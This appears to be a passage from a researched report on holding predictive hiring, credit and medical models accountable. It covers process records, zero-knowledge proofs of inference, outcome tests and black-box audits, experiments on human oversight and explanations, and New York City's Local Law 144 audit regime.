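| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | How often recruiters overrule the model |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | What the employer changed after a complaint |

Cobbe and colleagues argue for this breadth because problems often start outside the model, in its purpose or in its designers' assumptions. The American hospital model is a good example, since a record of the commissioning stage would show that somebody had chosen cost as its target. They also object that explanations leave it to the affected people to understand and challenge a model they had little choice about facing.

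They don't want organisations to record everything, because an investigator can get lost in too much material. Records should suit the body that will use them, so a court may need different ones from a bank's own risk staff.

Their most direct challenge to the need for a learned rule is that a reviewer can check whether a decision used the right facts without understanding how the model works. The reviewer can examine the designer's choice of inputs, the training data, the facts entered for the case and the output.

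This can fail in the hiring example, where a reviewer who sees a test score and a career history among the inputs may conclude that the model took both into account, although Rule B ignores the score. Ignoring the score is much like an official throwing away every applicant's test result, which would breach the duty to consider relevant information.

Cobbe and colleagues recognise that proxies make this duty hard to apply. Their framework also allows for studying the learned rule as part of testing or audit, so they disagree with advocates of explanation mainly about priorities. But they leave each organisation to work out which records its situation requires. They warn of "unwitting opacity", where staff fail to record something because they don't realise it matters. An employer that has never examined its model's rule could easily fail to record it for the same reason.

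### Proving that everyone faced the same model

Reading a rule has a weakness too, because an applicant who has seen it still can't be sure that the employer used it in her case. *Accountable Algorithms*, the article by Kroll and colleagues, therefore gives priority to procedural regularity, which means that an organisation applies the same rule to everyone and fixes it before knowing whom it will affect. Otherwise, a corrupt tax authority could guess what is in someone's tax return and design a rule that selects that person for an audit. Organisations also sometimes run a different version from the one inspectors approved, as some American election offices have done with voting software.

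The method relies on cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. A commitment is a short string computed from a file and a secret key. Nobody can work out the file from the string, and the organisation can't later produce a different file that matches it. The employer could use commitments as follows:

1. Before applications open, it publishes commitment *A* to its model.
2. For each applicant, it publishes commitment *B* to the inputs and commitment *C* to the decision.
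3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the model in *A*, applied to the inputs in *B*, gives the decision in *C*. Anyone can check this proof without learning what is in the envelopes.
4. If an applicant sues, the court can order the employer to hand over the files and keys, and can check that they match. If the employer refuses, the court can assume the worst.

It is possible to prove a calculation without showing it. One common technique is the sumcheck protocol, which Xia, Xu and Wang describe in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). It suits models because most of their computation consists of long sums.

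Suppose an applicant's score is the sum of four hidden numbers, 2, 5, 1 and 3, so the true total is 11. The first two add up to 7 and the last two to 4. The employer sends the checker the straight line 7 − 3*x*, which equals 7 when *x* is 0 and 4 when *x* is 1. The checker confirms that 7 + 4 = 11, picks a random *x*, and asks the employer to justify the line's value at that *x* in the same way, using half as many numbers.

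An employer that falsely claims a total of 12 has to send a different line, such as 8 − 4*x*. Two different lines cross at most once, so at almost any random *x* the false line has the wrong value, which the employer has to defend in the next round. In the last round, the checker compares the claim with a single value from the committed data. A sum of a million numbers takes only about 20 rounds. Real systems use more complicated formulas than straight lines and disguise the messages so that the checker learns nothing about the hidden numbers.

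### What the proofs cost

Checking a proof takes seconds at most, but producing one can be slow. According to Xia and colleagues, proving that a language model with 13 billion parameters processed one text of 2,048 tokens takes nearly 15 minutes on a data-centre chip. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for a model about half that size, and proposes a much faster scheme that rests on different assumptions from the usual cryptographic ones. Proving times are falling quickly. Xia and colleagues list a commercial system, Attestable, that handles 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion parameters. At that rate, 2,048 tokens would take under 40 seconds.

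Credit models are far smaller. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company can prove that it trained its model correctly on a committed dataset, without revealing the data or the model. For a model with 100 decision trees and data on about 30,000 credit-card customers, the proof took 22 minutes over a fast connection and 38 over a slower one, and the two computers exchanged 61 gigabytes. A bank that retrains its model once a year could easily do this. But the checker has to take part in the exchange, so this version can't convince the general public.

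Few organisations use such proofs yet. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four AI vendors it studied offered them. For language models that assess grant applications, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends hardware attestation for now, in which a protected part of a chip certifies which software ran. Attestation is much faster than such proofs, but people have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The paper also favours having an independent body keep the list of approved versions, because an agency that kept its own list would have a conflict of interest.

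### Why a bad rule can pass

If the employer committed to Rule B, all its proofs would be valid. They would also be valid if a clerk had entered a gap that never happened, because they show only that the calculation was done correctly, not that the inputs were true.

Kroll and colleagues point out that an organisation can also prove particular facts about a secret rule, for example that an applicant's credit score would be the same if her gender were reversed. That proof would catch a model that used gender directly, but not Rule B, which disadvantages women only through a proxy.

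*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) goes further by proving a limit on how far a secret model's selection rates can differ between two groups. The method calculates the limit from the model's weights and general facts about the groups, such as the difference between their average incomes. It does not test the model on a particular set of people, partly because the result might not hold for others. The proof took 343 seconds for a neural network with 47 million parameters. An employer could use this method to show that its results were acceptable without revealing its model, but a regulator would still have to decide which results to demand.

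### Testing the results

A common standard for hiring is the four-fifths rule, from US federal guidelines of 1978. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the guidelines generally treat the difference as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose the employer's 1,000 applicants are 500 women and 500 men.

| | Women invited | Men invited | Women's rate divided by men's |
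|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A (score of 70 or more) | 240 (48%) | 260 (52%) | 0.92 |
| Rule B (no career gap) | 200 (40%) | 300 (60%) | 0.67 |

Rule A passes the test and Rule B fails it, although both are right for 860 applicants. The auditor needs only each applicant's sex and the decision, and the test would work equally well on a model with hundreds of inputs. An employer with both models could choose Rule A on this evidence alone. Similar tests also revealed the bias in the hospital model and in Amsterdam's welfare model, so they are not a poor substitute for reading a rule.

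But the test needs enough people. With 1,000 applicants, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 3 percentage points between women and men, so Rule B's gap of 20 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 25 women and 25 men, Rule B might invite 10 women and 15 men. The ratio is still 0.67, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. A small employer could therefore use Rule B for years without the test producing clear evidence against it.

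An outcome test also requires the employer to have recorded each applicant's sex. Its result doesn't identify the cause, since a rule that penalised part-time work could produce the same 200 and 300 invitations. To repair the model rather than replace it, someone has to find out which criterion is responsible.

A more basic limit is that the test compares groups, while a rule can be bad for reasons unrelated to those groups. If men and women had career gaps equally often, Rule B would invite 250 of each, for a perfect ratio of 1.00, but it would still reject 100 high scorers because of their gaps. Perhaps many of them had been ill, but the employer could discover that pattern only if it had recorded illness.

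The test also cannot settle one person's complaint. The applicant who scored 82 and has a two-year gap would learn that women do worse than men under Rule B, but not whether the gap decided her case. A man with the same score and gap has the same complaint, even though the model appears to favour him, judging by the figures.

### How far queries can go

An auditor who can run the model on new cases can learn much more than one who has only past results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes this access, called black-box access, as the minimum for an informative audit. It works for any type of model, auditors can repeat a query as often as they like, and the outputs are direct evidence of how the model behaves.

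Queries can even reveal the influence of a fact that the model never reads. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, alter the other inputs as little as possible until nobody could use them to predict that fact. They then run the unchanged model on the altered data. The accuracy it loses is the fact's indirect influence:

influence = accuracy on the original data − accuracy on the altered data

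In the hiring example, 300 of the women have career gaps and 200 of the men do, so a gap is a clue to an applicant's sex. To remove the clue, the auditor deletes the gap from the records of 50 women and adds one to the records of 50 men. Each group then has 250 people with gaps. Rule B now gives these 100 people the opposite answer. If the auditor chose them at random and the rule is equally accurate for both sexes, its answers were correct for about 86 of them before the change and are correct for about 14 after it. Its overall accuracy falls by 7.2 percentage points, from 86% to about 79%.

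The auditor evens out the test scores too. This takes only 20 changes, and Rule A loses about 1.4 points. Sex therefore has about five times as much indirect influence on Rule B as on Rule A. The auditor could also trace the influence to career gaps by evening out one input at a time. But someone must first decide to investigate sex and have the data to do it.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. White-box access lets them examine the model's internal numbers and retrain it. What the paper calls outside-the-box access covers code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. Its main argument is that a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but, without further assumptions, can't rule one out. Auditors also tend to find only the kinds of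 problem they design queries for. With development records, they can see where the builders took shortcuts and test there first.

### When the provider knows about the audit

A model's answers to an auditor are good evidence only if the provider treats the auditor like any other user. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a provider who can recognise an audit may be able to hide unfairness by changing a small number of answers. The paper cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scams in its public library of advertisements, ran the same searches itself and deleted the scam advertisements it found.

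An auditor can include cases whose true answers she already knows, perhaps because she obtained them earlier as an ordinary customer. If the provider changes *m* of its *n* answers and the auditor has *k* such cases, the chance of catching at least one change is

1 − (1 − *q*·*m*/*n*)^*k*

Here *q* is the probability that the provider doesn't recognise one of these cases as a check. If it never recognises them (*q* = 1) and changes 4% of its answers, the auditor has a 34% chance of catching it with 10 known cases and an 87% chance with 50.

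Godinot and colleagues improve these odds by making the provider answer a much larger set of cases. The auditor uses encryption to retrieve only some of the answers without revealing which. To hide unfairness, the provider must then falsify many more answers, which makes detection more likely. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) suggests comparing the answers with what the auditor already knows about which answers are plausible. Most such defences assume that the auditor is honest, although *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers auditors who collude with the company they audit.

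A provider could also answer honestly and change the model afterwards. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, assume that the new model must repeat the old one's answers to the audited cases, since the auditor could ask again. They measure how much the difference between two groups' selection rates could still change. If the model is flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, that amount is

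2 − (*s*₁ + *s*₂)

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the shares of each group that the auditor has queried. The most the difference could ever change is 2, from one group getting every invitation to the other group getting them all. An auditor who has queried 10% of each group has reduced this only to 1.8. Which people she chose makes no difference, so no clever strategy can do better than random sampling.

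Real models are less flexible than that, so the researchers also tested several types on data about incomes, exam results and the defendants whom COMPAS scored. More flexible models left more room for manipulation. Linear models left very little room on the two larger datasets, while the most flexible models came close to the maximum of 2 on the income data. This is a reason to prefer simple models even if nobody reads them.

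Commitments address the same problem more directly. If the provider has committed to its model and proves that each decision came from it, it can't switch models undetected. Another solution is to give the auditor a copy of the model or a secure room in which to use one. Casper and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors and financial auditors already work with confidential material under comparable safeguards. An auditor with a private copy can run queries that the provider never sees. This would be useful even if she didn't try to interpret the model's internal numbers, which analysts can easily disagree about, as the experiments on circuits showed.

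### Should anyone make the prediction?

All these methods take for granted that an organisation should be predicting people's behaviour in the first place. Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan dispute this in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages about models that predict individuals' futures in order to make decisions about them, and selected eight consequential uses, including COMPAS. They then tested the developers' claims of accuracy, fairness and efficiency against seven objections:

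- A good prediction doesn't necessarily lead to a good decision.
- The outcome in the data often differs from the one people care about.
- The people in the training data often differ from those the model will judge.
- Nobody can predict individual lives very accurately.
- Technical adjustments can't fully repair differences in performance between groups.
- A proper way to contest decisions uses up much of the money that automation saves.
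- People change their behaviour once they know what the model rewards.

They found that all seven applied to each of the eight uses, and that redesigning the models would not easily remove them. They concluded that developers should have to show that such a system is not harmful, instead of critics having to show that it is.

If they are right, even a perfectly understood rule may be unacceptable. Even if a court knew exactly how a model predicts which defendants will miss a hearing, it could still do better to send reminders than to keep people in jail. Neither a valid proof nor a ratio of 1.00 would answer that objection. Amsterdam's Smart Check had a readable model, but the benefit recipients' council still wanted the city to stop the project.

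The argument is weaker where somebody has to choose. An employer with 1,000 applicants and 500 interview slots will select people by some method, and recruiters also make predictions, often from worse evidence. The fair comparison is between the model and whatever would replace it, which might be a recruiter's judgment or a lottery among qualified applicants. A lottery requires no predictions about them.

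### Which evidence catches which failure?

| Failure | Evidence that can catch it alone |
|---|---|
| The employer released a model that nobody had tested or approved | Process records |
| A hospital's model predicts cost instead of illness | Process records, if a reviewer questions the target; or an outcome test against illness |
| The employer used a different model for one applicant | Commitments with zero-knowledge proofs |
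| Women get far fewer invitations than men | An outcome test, with enough applicants and data on sex |
| A career gap decided one applicant's rejection | Queries that change that applicant's details |
| A model treats asthma as a sign of low risk | The learned rule |
| The organisation should not be predicting this outcome at all | None of them, although process records can show what the organisation was trying to achieve |

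The asthma case is the strongest challenge to the view that process records or outcome tests suffice, because a hospital could have had good records, valid proofs and accurate predictions and still missed the problem. An auditor with black-box access could have found it by changing each input in turn and asking a doctor about the results, but that is also a way of finding out what the model has learned.

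## Does this knowledge improve human oversight and trust?

Reading the asthma rule helped because the pneumonia researchers recognised it as dangerous and could change the model. Most people who oversee a model are in a weaker position. A recruiter or a doctor deals with one case at a time, often with the model's recommendation already on the screen. An auditor or a regulator examines the model itself and usually has more time. A rejected applicant sees only her own result and wants to know whether she can overturn it. Most experiments on explanations have tested people in the recruiter's or doctor's position.

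### Readable models and odd cases

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 members of the public that tested whether people use a model better when they can see how it works. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model had two or eight inputs, but both versions gave the same predictions for ordinary apartments.

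People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they had understood it. But they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-input version. Adjusting the model's price made people's estimates less accurate on average.

One of the test apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it overvalued the apartment. The mistake was visible in the formula, yet people who saw the formula gave estimates closer to the inflated price than people who didn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices, had the same result.

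In the third experiment, people made an estimate *u*₁ before they saw the model's prediction *m*, and a final estimate *u*₂ afterwards. The researchers measured how much weight people gave the model's advice:

weight = |*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|

Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. People gave about the same weight to the readable two-input model as to the hidden eight-input one. But those who saw a formula corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments, perhaps because they had looked at the apartment before the formula. A formula is little use to someone who hasn't noticed an unusual detail, such as a third bathroom. In the fourth experiment, some people also saw a note pointing out the unusual combination of rooms, and the disadvantage of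 seeing the formula practically disappeared.

### Clinicians

Professionals can miss such mistakes too. In a 2023 *JAMA* trial by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw a model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Some predictions came from deliberately biased models.

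According to Patient Safety Learning's summary, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their unaided level when they saw an ordinary model's predictions and explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw a biased model's predictions. Explanations did not mitigate this harm, even though they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80 (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*).

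Explanations may also add little when a model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. The last increase could easily be due to chance. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 other studies that measured clinicians' performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

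### Recruiters and loan officers

The closest experiment to this report's hiring example comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Germany and Italy. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

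About a third of the professionals had no model, a third had one that used gender and nationality, and a third had a "fair" one that did not. The researchers told people which kind of model they had and warned those whose model used gender and nationality that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They also showed how the model graded each characteristic, so a recruiter might see two pluses beside "male" and two minuses beside "female".

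The professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one. Those who worked alone favoured women, while those with the discriminatory model favoured men. With the fair model, the gender difference disappeared but the bias over nationality remained. Telling people exactly how a model discriminates may therefore not stop them from following it. The experiment can't show whether the explanations helped at all, because no group had a model without them.

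*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the team's full report, also gives the average performance of the applicants people chose and of those the models recommended.

| | Sums solved by the person hired | Points repaid on a loan of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| People's choices, no model | 59.1 | 109.1 |
| People's choices, fair model | 59.9 | 107.2 |
| People's choices, discriminatory model | 59.9 | 109.8 |
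| Always following the fair model | 61.2 | 114.9 |
| Always following the discriminatory model | 64.8 | 119.8 |

People gained almost nothing from either model because they overruled it so often. The last two rows may exaggerate the gains they missed, since the researchers did not test the models on separate data. But the discriminatory model picked the best performers, so people had a financial reason to accept its advice, as an employer's staff might.

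In other experiments, people have deferred to a model far more readily, a tendency known as automation bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people picked three of five candidates to interview for jobs such as housekeeper or nurse practitioner. With no AI recommendations, or balanced ones, people chose White and non-White candidates equally often. When the recommendations favoured one group, people favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. In some conditions they did so even when they thought the recommendations were poor. The main candidates had equally good résumés, so people may have felt they lost nothing by agreeing, whereas the German and Italian professionals could see differences they cared about.

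Wilson and colleagues varied how biased the recommendations were, but not what people knew about the rule behind them. They found that a different kind of knowledge could help. When people first took a short test of their own unconscious associations between race and status, they selected candidates who didn't fit the stereotype up to 13% more often.

Human review can also make a model's results fairer. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), an algorithm's suggestions to recruiters scored at most 0.699 on a measure of gender fairness, where higher is fairer. The shortlists that recruiters made from those suggestions scored 0.791, which closed most of the gap with the 0.813 scored by recruiters who searched by hand without suggestions. Because the comparison is between stages of recruiting, it doesn't show whether recruiters would have done better if they had known the algorithm's rule.

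### A promising result that may be due to chance

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, report that showing people a model's bias makes their own decisions fairer. They asked 48 members of the public to grant or deny parole in three conditions: alone, with a model's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the model's racial bias. The recommendations and charts were simulated. They measured the absolute difference between each participant's accuracy on Black candidates and on White candidates.

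The average gap fell from one condition to the next, but the number of candidates rose from 8 to 16 to 32, and smaller samples produce larger gaps by chance. The last column below shows the average gap for someone with no racial bias who is right 60% of the time, which was about the average accuracy in all three conditions.

| Condition | Candidates of each race | Average gap observed | Gap expected by chance |
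|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4 | 26.6 points | 27 points |
| With recommendation | 8 | 16.7 points | 19 points |
| With recommendation and bias chart | 16 | 11.1 points | 14 points |

The difference in the number of candidates could explain the whole improvement, because the observed gaps are no larger than an unbiased person would produce. The researchers had concluded from a simulation beforehand that this difference would not matter. Repeating the study with equal numbers would settle the question.

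### The average effect

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 27 articles on tasks in which people choose between set answers. The measure is the standardised mean difference:

*d* = (average score with explanations − average score without) / standard deviation of the scores

Among 7,706 participants, adding explanations to a model's predictions improved people's performance by 0.09 standard deviations over predictions alone. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person given explanations would outperform about 54% of people given only predictions, where 50% would mean no effect. The improvement was 0.05 standard deviations in the most reliable studies, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.28 in the least reliable. Predictions and explanations together improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with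 no help, so people seem to benefit mainly from the predictions.

The differences between types of explanation could be due to chance: lists of influential inputs scored 0.11, similar past cases 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. All the figures concern accuracy, so they don't show whether explanations make decisions fairer or easier to justify.

### Felt and warranted trust

Trust in a model is warranted if there is good evidence that it works well enough for its task, but an explanation can increase people's trust without changing the model. In the first apartment experiment, people were 0.25 points more confident on a five-point scale in the readable two-input model than in the hidden eight-input one, although the two gave identical predictions for ordinary apartments. The difference was not significant in the second experiment, so the effect is probably small.

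Extra confidence matters more when it leads people to accept bad advice. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) describes an experiment in which tools that explained a model's advice improved people's understanding and raised their trust. The higher trust partly explained why they also relied on the model too much. People who trusted the model more were less likely to keep their own correct answer when the model contradicted it.

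The German and Italian professionals had the opposite problem, as what they learned hardly changed their trust. Despite the warning about discrimination, those with the discriminatory model rated its fairness and accuracy as highly as the others rated the fair model's.

In medical imaging, explanations raised clinicians' trust in 24 of 33 assessments, a much more consistent effect than any they had on clinicians' performance. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns that persuasive but vague heat maps can hide a model's failures and make doctors overconfident. This can happen even if no company has deliberately built a model to fool the explanation method.

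A fall in trust can be a good result. The review of 13 clinical performance studies also covers ten studies of attitudes. Trust rose in four of these, fell in three and did not change in three. Some of the falls occurred when an explanation accompanied wrong advice, which should make a doctor suspicious. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites the view that trust should be appropriate rather than as high as possible. Measuring only whether explanations raise trust doesn't distinguish useful explanations from persuasive ones, so researchers also have to check whether people trust the model more when it is right and less when it is wrong.

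### Bad explanations, or bad conditions?

If the explanations in these experiments were poor, as supporters of explanations can argue, the problem seems more likely to be their presentation than their accuracy. The apartment formula was the model's exact rule, yet people still overlooked the model's mistake. A single note about the odd combination of rooms helped more than the full formula did. Accuracy also has an effect, and *Imperfections of XAI* (2025), a study of 136 people, confirms that incorrect explanations change how much people rely on a model and how well they perform with it.

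Lack of practice is a stronger explanation. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same 74 studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that participants were told the right answer after each case in only 10 of them. Without that feedback, people can hardly learn when to believe a model.

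Berger and colleagues compared how well people did with AI against how well the people or the AI did alone, whichever was better, again in standard deviations. People with AI did 0.31 worse when they had explanations but no feedback, and 0.30 better when they had both, although the plausible range for the second figure runs from 0.18 worse to 0.48 better. None of the studies directly compared feedback with no feedback, so some other difference between the studies may explain these results.

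If good oversight depends mainly on feedback, many real overseers will struggle to get it. A radiologist may learn within days whether a diagnosis was right, but a recruiter may wait a year to find out how a new employee performs, and never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. An employer could still train recruiters on past cases with known outcomes.

Time pressure might also matter, but Wilson and colleagues gave everyone the same four minutes for each set of résumés, so their results can't show what people would do with more time.

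The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study could overrule the model whenever they liked and often did, so lack of authority doesn't explain the results. Follow-up interviews suggest a different obstacle. The 13 volunteers interviewed put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. A reviewer in Colorado must understand the principal factors behind an output and not simply defer to it, but could do both and still approve a bad decision if nobody has said which factors are unacceptable.

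### Auditors and regulators

Little of this evidence applies directly to auditors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that a regulator who wants to know why someone was refused a loan may need a different approach from a data scientist looking for faults or a manager making a business decision. An auditor can also spend days on one model, run tests on it and ask a specialist about anything odd, so the apartment participants' main difficulty, too much detail beside each case, should trouble an auditor less.

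The Joint Research Centre's experiment offers some indirect evidence. Its fair model is what an auditor might get by telling the provider to remove gender and nationality from the inputs. Professionals who used this model no longer favoured either sex, a change that warnings to users of the other model had not produced. They were still biased over nationality, because removing an input from a model doesn't remove its users' own preferences. An auditor could order the removal after seeing only the list of inputs, without knowing the rule the model had learned.

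The evidence that knowing a model's learned rules helps auditors comes mostly from single cases, such as the pneumonia model, so nobody knows how often a typical auditor would find faults this way. Researchers could find out by planting known faults in several models, giving some auditors the learned rules and others only process records and test results, and counting the faults each group finds.

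### Contesting a decision

Explanations could show people affected by a decision how to get a better result next time, for instance by paying off a loan, or help them argue that the decision was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (2026) points out that researchers have paid far more attention to the first use. It argues that common methods, including LIME and counterfactual explanations, are of limited value for the second.

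Learning that her two-year gap decided her case gives the rejected applicant enough to contest the decision if the gap is a clerical error. But if the gap is real, she has to show that it is a bad reason to reject her. For that, she would need to know how well people with gaps and high scores tend to perform, which only the employer can find out. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) cites a further worry, that an explanation may miss the factor that made the difference.

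*Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes giving people access to evidence before they go to court, because most challenges to algorithmic decisions go through internal appeals, workplace disputes and platforms' own procedures. Even full knowledge of an algorithm may not be enough to win a claim. The paper discusses six platform cases in which the algorithm received full scrutiny, and all six claims failed on points of legal doctrine.

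These are mostly arguments, and there is little direct evidence on whether explanations help people win appeals. The Australian welfare recipients who found the error in their own debt notices are an encouraging example, but they were checking a short formula that officials had written.

Explanations might discourage justified appeals. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a study in which people considered decisions fairer when they got clear, individual reasons, whether a person or a machine had decided. A plausible reason could therefore persuade someone to accept a refusal that an appeal would have overturned. Counting appeals would not reveal this, because a drop could also mean that people had correctly understood why they were refused. A better test would randomly include explanations in some refusal letters,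 have experts identify the wrong refusals in each group, and compare how many of those were reversed on appeal.

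## What do current audit trails lack, and what would fill the gap?

Anyone who reviews a refusal months later, for an appeal or an experiment, depends on the records the employer kept at the time. An employer that uses a predictive model may have up to five kinds. The table shows what each might contain for a model that has learned Rule B and so rejects everyone with a career gap.

| Record | What it is | Possible contents for the hiring model |
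|---|---|---|
| Model card | A short description of a model for people who may use it | Predicts job performance; right in 86% of test cases |
| Experiment tracker | Software that saves the settings and results of each training run | Run 41: 1,000 past applicants, two inputs, 86% right |
| Registry | A list of model versions, or of all the tools an organisation uses | Version 3 replaced version 2 in March |
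| Decision log | An entry for each case | Score 82, career gap, version 3, reject, confirmed by a recruiter |
| Commissioned audit | An outside firm's report on the results | Women's selection rate is 0.67 of men's |

Someone who read all these entries would still not know that a career gap always leads to rejection.

Many organisations also keep such records badly. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) review research and conclude that documentation is often incomplete and logging often weak. Developers who work on several projects at once tend to see documentation as slow and optional. There seem to be no good figures on how many organisations use model cards or experiment trackers. Registries can also be incomplete. New York City publishes a yearly list of the algorithmic tools its agencies use, but relies on the agencies to report them, according to City & State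 (2026).

### New York City's hiring audits

Researchers know more about commissioned audits because New York City has required employers to publish summaries of them since July 2023. The requirement comes from Local Law 144, which covers software that plays a large part in choosing people for jobs or promotions. Employers that use such software must also have an independent auditor test it every year and tell candidates about it. Under the rule text in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, an auditor isn't independent if they helped build, distribute or use the software, or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor.

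The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Under its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), the audit must give a selection rate for each sex and for each race or ethnicity. As in the four-fifths test, the auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest rate to get the group's impact ratio. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median in place of the selection rate. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish Rule B's 0.67 and keep using the model, although other discrimination law would still apply.

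*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules also let the auditor decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) show why this freedom matters in *Auditing the Audits*. They collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Most reports used data from real applicants, but 16% used test data, which the rules allow when there is too little real data. In one case, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit couldn't reveal anything about how the tool treats people.

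Even real data may come from other employers, because employers that use the same tool can pool their records. An employer can therefore post an audit based on data from few or none of its own applicants.

Missing data create a further problem, as 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far this could change the results. If *x* applicants did not state their group, and a given group has *n* known applicants, *s* of them selected, its true selection rate lies somewhere between

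*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

Suppose the employer uses Rule A, which invites 240 of 500 women and 260 of 500 men, for a ratio of 0.92. Another 300 applicants left the question about sex blank. If all 300 were women whom the model rejected, women's selection rate would be 240/800, or 30%, and the ratio would fall to 0.58. If all 300 were women whom the model invited, the ratio would be 1.30. Under these extreme assumptions, 70% of the published ratios could be below the four-fifths mark of 0.8, compared with 28% under the milder assumption that the missing applicants resemble the others.

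### How many employers complied?

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and for the notices that tell candidates about a tool. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

We can't tell from these numbers how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same software may therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may have commissioned an audit and kept the result private. The study calls this "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell whether the employer is complying.

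The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had examined 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same audits and identified at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% of these never reached the department. One caller learned that the complaint should go to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits.)

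All 32 companies had published something, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that never did. It shows that publishing a record achieves little if the body that receives it can't or doesn't check it.

The city replied that it had no evidence of widespread violations, and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Enforcement may still become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with more money and staff, a new data analysis division and an early interest in algorithmic decisions. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated tools affect employees.

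### What the records leave out

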